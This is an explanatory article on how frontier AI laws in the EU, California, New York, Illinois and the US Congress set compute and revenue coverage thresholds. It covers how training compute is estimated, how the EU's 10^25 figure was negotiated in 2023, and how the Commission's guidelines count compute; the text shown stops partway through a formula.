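# Fights over compute and revenue thresholds for frontier AI obligations

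## How a coverage threshold works

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, apply to only some of the companies that build AI. Each law needs a coverage threshold, a measurable condition that determines whether its duties apply to a model or company. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one, as do the statutes that California, New York and Illinois enacted in 2025 and 2026 and a bill now before the US Congress. Lawmakers have based these thresholds on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, the cost of that arithmetic, the company's revenue, and its spending on AI development. The choice among these measurements has been one of the most contested parts of AI legislation, because changing the measurement or the number can exempt a company without weakening the law's duties.

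### What lies on each side of the line

California's legislature explained why it limited the law's coverage in the findings of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. One aim was to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and left that case to later legislation.

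SB 53 mostly requires disclosure from the companies it covers. It targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each new release, covering details such as intended uses and restrictions, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Developers that also meet a size test must publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, and how they protect the model's weights from theft. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their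 own internal use of their models. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for the larger developers, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from California and New York.

In California and New York, developers below the threshold have very few obligations. California encourages developers of lesser models to report incidents but does not require it. New York does not treat a company of any size as a frontier developer if it only licenses or hosts someone else's model or builds products on top of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU requires more of developers below its upper tier. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and follow copyright law, according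 to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers of models in the upper tier, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

Legislators fear capability, so a law could in principle test for it directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. According to the paper, regulators more often use compute, revenue or expenditure because these proxies, though imperfect, are easier to administer and predictable for companies. Before training, a developer knows the size of the training run it has budgeted for but cannot be sure how the model will score.

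SB 53 lists factors that a state department must weigh when it reviews the definitions, and this list comes close to specifying a good threshold. Developers should be able to tell early, if possible before training starts, whether the law will apply to them. The determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A compute threshold lets developers tell early and is reasonably simple, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

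Any proxy for risk will burden some companies whose real risk is low (what Brundage and colleagues call a false positive) and let some riskier ones through with little scrutiny (a false negative). A fair amount of the argument about thresholds is about which error is worse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what they want the policy to achieve before choosing one.

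### Counting the arithmetic

The most common threshold counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications or additions. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a speed, which is measured in operations per second. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used a speed for data centres, setting reporting duties for computing clusters that had fast internal networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, the total at which the American state laws begin to apply.

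Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a language model the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens (the words and word fragments of the training text). The 6 has a simple origin. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another four.

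Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient test because Meta published all three quantities. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

and 3.8 × 10^25 is also the figure that Meta reports. The model lies at nearly four times the EU's line of 10^25 and at 38 percent of the American line of 10^26. A European regulator presumes that it belongs in the top tier; under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, it is not a frontier model. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens of text. To reach the EU line it needed only about 4 trillion.

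Meta's figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. SB 53 also counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and the EU counts the cumulative total. This hardly matters for Llama, because the later stages would have to have used more than one and a half times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10^26. But 6*ND* on the pre-training data gives only a lower bound for developers that now put much more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

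Small models fall far below both thresholds. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same formula to a list of open models. The largest total among those with eight billion parameters is 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU threshold, for a model that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, the paper counts only the active parameters as *N*. This choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens has an estimated total of 6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, above the American threshold. The lower estimate is correct because parameters that aren't used on a token add no computation.

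### How statutes put their tests together

Who has to comply depends partly on whether a threshold applies to the model or the company. The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to the model, so a start-up and a trillion-dollar company that train identical models face the same presumption. The state laws apply one threshold to the model and another to the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one with that intention, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these definitions as materially identical across the three states.

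The revenue does not have to come from AI, and it includes that of affiliates, which are companies under common control. A small laboratory owned by a big retailer would therefore count as large from its first frontier model, while an independent laboratory funded by investors stays in the lower tier as long as its sales are low.

Where a law has two conditions, the word between them can matter more than the numbers. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill whose text the Illinois General Assembly publishes, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* at a compute cost above $100 million. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same two figures and required both. Take an invented company, Petrel, that trains a model of 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens and pays $140 million for the computing. Its training compute is 5.4 × 10^25. Under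 the "or" rule Petrel is in, because the cost alone is enough. Change "or" to "and" and Petrel is out, because it now has to exceed 10^26 as well, and it has done barely half of that. The model and whatever danger it poses are the same in both cases. (Being in is not always a burden, either. SB 3444 offers developers a shield from liability if they publish safety protocols, so there Petrel would lose a protection.)

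Adding a condition with "or" can only widen a law's reach, while adding one with "and" can only narrow it, so a bill with more conditions may be weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill now before Congress, joins its conditions with "and". A large frontier developer must have had both gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. If Petrel went on to train a model above 10^26, having spent $1.2 billion over three years and sold $40 million of services, it would be a frontier developer under the bill but not a large one.

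Statutes also differ in whether a company can contest its model's classification. In the three states, crossing 10^26 makes a model a frontier model, even if tests show it to be harmless. In the EU, crossing 10^25 creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the classification holds unless the company shows that it should not apply. The company may contest it with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

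The European Union can also cover models below its compute threshold. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters the systemic-risk tier if it meets any of the listed conditions, one of which is a European Commission decision that its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria for that decision, in an annex that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A European developer just under the threshold may therefore still be covered, whereas an American one at 9 × 10^25 operations can be certain that it is not, whatever the results of its safety tests.

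Most of these laws have more than one tier, so developers don't take on every duty at a single threshold. The Commission's guidelines put the entry point for general-purpose models at roughly 10^23 operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, with the systemic-risk tier a hundred times higher. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers in the FRONTIER Act, each adding to the duties of the one below. All frontier developers must publish a report with each model and notify the government of incidents. Large developers must also have a safety framework and an annual compliance audit. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

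Enforcement, as well as paperwork, can depend on a developer's tier. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, both large and smaller frontier developers have to report a safety incident within 72 hours. But only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also pay to run the office that supervises them.

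### The instruments in December 2026

SB 53 is the only American statute of the group already in effect, having started on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended text on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That law and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that the size test in that draft was still $500 million in revenue. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to House committees in July.

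| Instrument | Date | Coverage threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force August 2024 | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or Commission decision | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million training cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
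| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; large tier: revenue over $500 million | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Large tier: revenue over $500 million | Discussion draft |
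| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; large tier: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; very large tier: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Pending in House committees |

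## The case for training compute, and the EU's 10^25 line

Nearly all of these instruments use training compute, an idea that was new to lawmakers in 2023. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces it to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and to a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. That paper suggested, as "one simple approach", treating any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. A foundation model is a large model that many different products can build on, and the AI Act eventually used the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. By the end of 2023, the White House had adopted 10^26 as a reporting threshold and the EU's negotiators had agreed on 10^25.

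### Why researchers favoured compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued, mostly on practical grounds, that regulators need some way to pick out models for a closer look, and that compute does this better than any other measurement now available. They did not claim that compute measures danger well.

One reason to use training compute is that the figure is available early. Some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, have to be in place during training, when nobody can count the model's users or test the finished version. Developers already have a compute figure by then, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so companies plan it in detail.

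The figure is also easy to obtain, and it is a single number that, unlike benchmarks, does not go out of date. Heim and Koessler add that the cloud companies that rent out chips could confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or data. Ansari finds that current regimes rely on self-reported figures, so this advantage is still only potential.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. If it cuts training compute without changing its methods, it gets a weaker and probably less dangerous model. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is a fair description of motives, but the effect for a regulator is the same, because a model as capable as last year's best can then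 fall below the threshold.

The argument linking compute to risk has three steps. Researchers have found that a model's loss (roughly, its error when predicting text) falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more. Heim and Koessler accept that all three correlations are imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself, which are unrelated to the training run. They conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

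Their last argument concerns small developers. An Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 operations would occupy a thousand of these chips for a year, and a run of 10^26 would occupy ten thousand. Heim and Koessler put the cost of computing at about $7 million for 10^25 and $70 million for 10^26, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out salaries and experiments. Universities and most start-ups cannot spend that on one model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

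This argument is much stronger at 10^26 than at 10^25. A well-funded start-up can raise $7 million, and such start-ups were central to the European dispute.

### A filter before closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine, then base most further requirements on the results. They reason that such a crude measure should trigger only duties that are light or that a regulator can later lift, and that heavier duties need better evidence. Under their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the line notifies the regulator, tests the model for dangerous capabilities such as helping with hacking, and may have to take a few precautions in the meantime. The precautions can end if the tests find nothing dangerous; otherwise, the safeguards depend on what the tests find. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise accepts compute as an initial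 filter but not as a direct basis for high-stakes decisions.

Other fields already use thresholds as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without requiring evidence that a given platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler would not apply the compute filter to most AI law. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright infringement can happen with a model of any size, so the rules on neither should depend on training compute.

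Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 kept close to this limited role, since the duties it set above its compute threshold were mostly to report information. Companies developing or planning a model above 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government and report how they protected the model's weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and describe what they had done about the problems found.

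Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which is critical of such thresholds, describes the order's basic intention as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their development and safety plans. It calls compute thresholds fine for that "contingent and transitory need", but unsuitable for rules that impose real costs on developers. Supporters and critics of compute thresholds therefore differed little over the order, which has since been revoked. They disagree about how much a law can require on the basis of a compute threshold, and the EU requires more than the order did.

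### The European drafts of 2023

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI. Companies that supplied models to others had little to do beyond cooperating with the businesses that built products on them. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, kept to high-risk uses when it adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Kutterer points out that under the Council's text, a model provider could avoid regulation by excluding high-risk uses in its usage policy.

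The European Parliament took the opposite approach. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in negotiations called trilogues, and the coverage threshold changed with almost every draft.

| Date in 2023 | Text | Trigger for the stricter model duties | Developers outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's position | Being a foundation model | No foundation-model developer |
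| October | Spanish presidency's tiers | Training compute; for widely used systems, number of users | Those with smaller models and few users |
| November | French, German and Italian paper | None, with codes of conduct in place of binding rules | All |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency's draft | Over 10^26 operations, or 10,000 registered business users in the EU, or designation | Those below both numbers, unless designated |
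| 6 December | Compromise text | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Those below 10^25, however many customers they have, unless designated |

Parliament's text required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. According to Inside Privacy, they also had to register the model in an EU database before release. Developers of generative AI had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The text had no size test, so a start-up with one small model would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

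Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023, so its officials had to find a compromise. In October they proposed three tiers, described in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). All foundation models would meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by a compute figure, would also undergo testing by outside experts. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with many registered business or retail users. The Decoder, citing Reuters, put that threshold at 45 million users, the same number the Digital Services Act uses for platforms, and reported the objection that smaller platforms could be just as risky.

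Kutterer reports that negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousandfold range. At the lowest value, a single A100 chip could have trained a regulated model in a little over five weeks, and many university laboratories would have fallen into the upper tier.

Industry objected to a compute threshold before anyone had settled on a number. The European AI Forum, an association of European AI businesses, issued a joint statement with Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, and two smaller companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. They rejected the compute definition and claimed that compute and capability were not correlated. This was an overstatement that scaling research contradicts, and the statement also confused the total number of operations with operations per second. The signatories proposed basing obligations on openness instead. Whatever their size,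 developers who published their models and documentation would have no further obligations, while those who kept their models closed would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) conceded that scale and capability go together, but only as long as the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stay the same, and developers change these constantly. It added that training compute would not distinguish a model tested thoroughly for safety from one hardly tested at all if both used the same amount. Google also objected to user counts because they become known only after release, they are hard to establish when other companies build on a model, and a few users in a critical sector can cause more harm than millions with trivial requests. It preferred performance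 tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

The example of the two models is a good reason not to let compute decide what safeguards a model needs, but a weaker reason not to use it to choose which models to test. A regulator that used compute as a filter would examine both models and find the difference. Google also admitted that the performance tests it wanted were "not commonly established or defined", so a law that had to work within two years could not easily rely on them.

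### The revolt of November

The negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers at the trilogue of 24 October, according to DLA Piper (2023). On 7 November the Spanish presidency added an enforcement plan, summarised in Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Under this plan, only the Commission could investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, and "high-impact" models would face adversarial testing.

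Days later the talks broke down. France and Germany wanted the rules for foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room, he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

Accounts of the reversal give European AI companies a large role. IAPP reported that France and Germany argued the proposed rules would hurt domestic firms such as Mistral, a French start-up. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, noted that Mistral had "loudly raised concerns" about the compliance burden. Aleph Alpha had already signed the October statement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the change of course in Germany, France and Italy to pressure from their domestic AI companies. These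 reports establish what the companies wanted and that governments cited their interests. They are weaker evidence that the companies caused the reversal, because the Council had preferred since 2022 to regulate uses rather than models.

It is also unclear how much a compute threshold alone would have affected Mistral at the time. Google's paper mentions Mistral 7B, the company's small open model with about seven billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model that size would need about 240 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^25 operations. Mistral had more to fear from duties on all foundation models, a threshold based on users if its products became popular, and a compute threshold once it trained a much larger model.

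The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", as Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. They wanted the Act to regulate the application of AI, not the technology itself. Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe. There would be no sanctions at first, and penalties would follow only if companies systematically broke the codes. An official in Parliament called the paper "a declaration of war", according to a Euractiv report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

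The paper had a weakness as industrial policy, because releasing every model developer from binding duties would have protected Mistral but also OpenAI and Google. A threshold could separate Mistral from the other two, and it let governments keep most European firms out of the strict tier for the time being while Parliament kept binding rules for the largest models. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) describes the eventual tiers as a compromise between the three governments' opposition to model rules and Parliament's wish for duties on every foundation model.

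### From 10^26 to 10^25

The Commission responded with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing. Technical negotiators still made no progress on 27 November. The next day the Spanish presidency circulated a full draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which set two numerical thresholds. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and as having a significant impact on the internal market if it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Either was enough to put the model in the systemic-risk tier, though the provider could contest the classification. The Commission's new AI Office could also decide to place a model in that tier.

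The business-user test would have covered a different kind of company from the compute test. A start-up with a cheap, efficient model and a good sales team could have met the business-user test without training a large model, while a laboratory with an enormous model and few customers would have been covered only because of its compute. The figure of 45 million users from the October reports does not appear in this draft.

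Member states' ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported. By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had cut the compute figure to 10^25 and removed the business-user test as an automatic trigger. It moved the 10,000-user figure to an annex, as one factor for the AI Office to weigh when considering whether to designate a model. The new draft kept some of the old numbering, including references to a deleted clause on market reach.

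The compromise text also shifted duties between the tiers. The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by standardised methods. The December text limited this duty to providers in the systemic-risk tier and added explicit duties for them to carry out adversarial testing and report energy consumption. Open-source models were exempt from most of the basic duties, but not from the systemic-risk duties if they crossed the threshold. The upper tier therefore carried more duties and took less compute to enter. Developers below it benefited, especially those with popular but inexpensive models.

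Negotiators reached political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December and kept the 10^25 threshold. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to experts, OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the only model that would automatically meet it. On that count, the previous week's figure of 10^26 could have covered at most one existing model. At 10^25, the strict tier began with a single American company, and European developers had time before their models grew large enough to fall under it.

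The EU's final figure of 10^25 has little scientific basis. The July 2023 paper linked 10^26 to "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Kutterer found it unclear whether the Act's "high-impact capabilities" meant the same thing, and how 10^25 related to either.

### Classification under Articles 51 and 52

The enacted law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises whenever a better model appears, but the number in Article 51 changes only if the Commission amends it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), therefore presents the figure as provisional. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for an "initial threshold", to be adjusted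 as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. The recital gives no reason for choosing 10^25. Its cumulative count includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, whereas Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training.

Article 52 sets the procedure, which closely follows the December compromise. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Since developers budget compute in advance, the two-week period can start before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks, but the provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification and the duties of the upper tier apply. The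 Commission can also designate a model it discovers that was not notified, and it publishes a list of the models in the tier.

Kutterer compares this right of rebuttal to the one in the Digital Markets Act, under which large technology companies can contest their designation as "gatekeepers". Platforms that object to their status under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, have to go to court. Kutterer suggests that legislators may have been more lenient with AI providers because they knew so little about the systemic risks of highly capable models. The same uncertainty could make rebuttals common. The AI Act defines systemic risks in terms of high-impact capabilities, and defines those in terms of what the best models can do, which gives providers many grounds for dispute.

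The rebuttal deals with harmless models above the line, and designation with dangerous or very influential ones below it. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training required
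- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- reach in the internal market, with the presumption at 10,000 business users
- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex has no figure

The Act still counts as evidence several measurements that negotiators had considered as automatic triggers or that other legislatures later adopted. A provider that the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment if it gives reasons.

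Whether customer numbers are a trigger or only a piece of evidence makes a considerable difference to a company. Suppose a European start-up trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and signs up 30,000 businesses in the Union. Under the draft of 28 November, the customer numbers would have put the model in the upper tier, and the start-up would have had two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the Act, the start-up has nothing to notify as long as the model's capabilities fall short of the frontier. The Commission may presume that the model has a high impact on the market, but it still has to weigh the other criteria and take a formal decision. Until then, the start-up has only the basic duties of any general-purpose model provider.

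## How the European Commission's guidelines count compute

The AI Act sets no compute threshold for its lower tier. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. One of its recitals adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should qualify, but does not define "large". A start-up with a modest model therefore could not tell whether it had to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, or had no duties.

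The Commission filled this gap with guidelines. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) put a working paper out for comment on 22 April 2025. The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), came out on 18 July, two weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

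Both versions of the guidelines rely on training compute, which combines the recital's two measures, parameters and data, in one number. In both, the Commission conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. The AI Office thought benchmarks were not yet mature enough and wanted a criterion that small companies could check easily. The July text allows benchmarks to be added later.

| Rule | Draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
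|---|---|---|
| Compute above which a model normally counts as general-purpose | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Outputs that count | Text or images | Text, speech, text-to-image, text-to-video |
| Tolerance for estimates | 5% | 30% |
| Estimate due before the main training run | Pre-training compute | Cumulative compute |
| Another company's modification brings basic duties | Above about 3 × 10^21 operations | Above a third of the original model's compute |
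| Another company's modification brings systemic-risk duties | Above about 3 × 10^24 operations, or if original and modification together exceed 10^25 | Above a third of the original model's compute, if the original has systemic risk |

### From 10^22 to 10^23

The AI Office arrived at 10^22 by looking at four unnamed models of about the size given in the recital. Three were language models, trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 operations, and the fourth was an image generator trained with 1.2 × 10^23. In July the Commission dropped the two smallest and added six others. It explained in a footnote that non-commercial groups had trained some of the earlier examples purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Seven of the eight models in the new sample used at least 10^23 operations. Changing the sample was as much a decision about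 whom to regulate as a correction of the evidence, because the recital does not distinguish between academic and commercial developers.

The models no longer covered are those that generate text or images and took between 10^22 and 10^23 operations to train. A model with a billion parameters would reach this range with about 1.7 trillion to 17 trillion training tokens. Two of the AI Office's examples fall in this compute range: a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 3.8 billion trained on 3.3 trillion. Developers who release such models as open source gained less from the change than others, because the Act already exempts most free and open-source models from the documentation duties. The change relieved them of the duties to have a copyright policy and provide a summary of training data.

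When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that were still above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The new threshold only loosely matches the recital's one billion parameters. One model in the July sample has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The model with 3.8 billion parameters is below it. The Commission allows exceptions. A model below 10^23 still counts if it is unusually general, and a model above it does not count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

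### Speech, video and code

The draft's presumption did not cover a speech model trained with 10^23 operations, although good benchmark results could still qualify it. The European Commission now treats speech as a form of language, on the grounds that a model that generates language in any form can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also added text-to-video models, and it narrowed "images" to text-to-image models, because a user can ask such a model for almost any picture.

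In July the Commission slightly weakened the case for excluding coding models. The AI Office had earlier given a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not count, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped that example and noted that text includes code. A company with a large coding model can still argue that it is too narrow to count, but can no longer cite the example.

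Other specialised models are easier to classify. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech meets the criterion, but it is not a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe. The Commission also treats an image upscaler as meeting the criterion because it generates images, although the criterion mentions only images made from text. The upscaler is not a general-purpose model either if it can only upscale. A chess or weather model does not meet the criterion. The examples are less helpful for models that can do a few tasks. The Commission considered a precise list of capabilities unfeasible, so a developer whose model transcribes, translates and summarises speech has to judge for itself whether those tasks count as a wide range.

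### What goes into the total

Which computation a developer counts depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer builds a model by merging the weights of existing models, the compute that went into those models also counts.

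Developers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming, which measure a model's capabilities without improving them
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where people learned something but the model did not
- the training of a "parent" model from which the developer distils another
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
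- calculations that the hardware repeats only to save memory

Synthetic data can make a large difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model only runs forwards. Suppose a developer has a model of 400 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens, then keeps the best tenth as training data. The writing takes

$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 8 \times 10^{24}$$

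operations, four-fifths of the way to the systemic-risk line before any training on the result. Counting only the tokens it kept would give a tenth of that. The Commission requires the larger figure, because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the good ones.

The same developer could apparently leave the whole 8 × 10^24 out of its count by making the data public. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That reason is sensible for text scraped from the web, but the wording also covers a dataset that the developer has just generated and published itself, for which the reason is weak.

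The exclusion for distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, also favours some developers. If a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model and 6 × 10^24 to train a small one to imitate it, the small model's total excludes the operations used to train the large model. Operations used to generate private training data with the large model do count, but they will often be a small fraction of those used to train it. A distilled model may therefore be considerably more capable than one would expect from its official total.

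### Estimates and the 30 percent margin

A developer can estimate its total from the model's design, with the 6*ND* formula, or from its hardware. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

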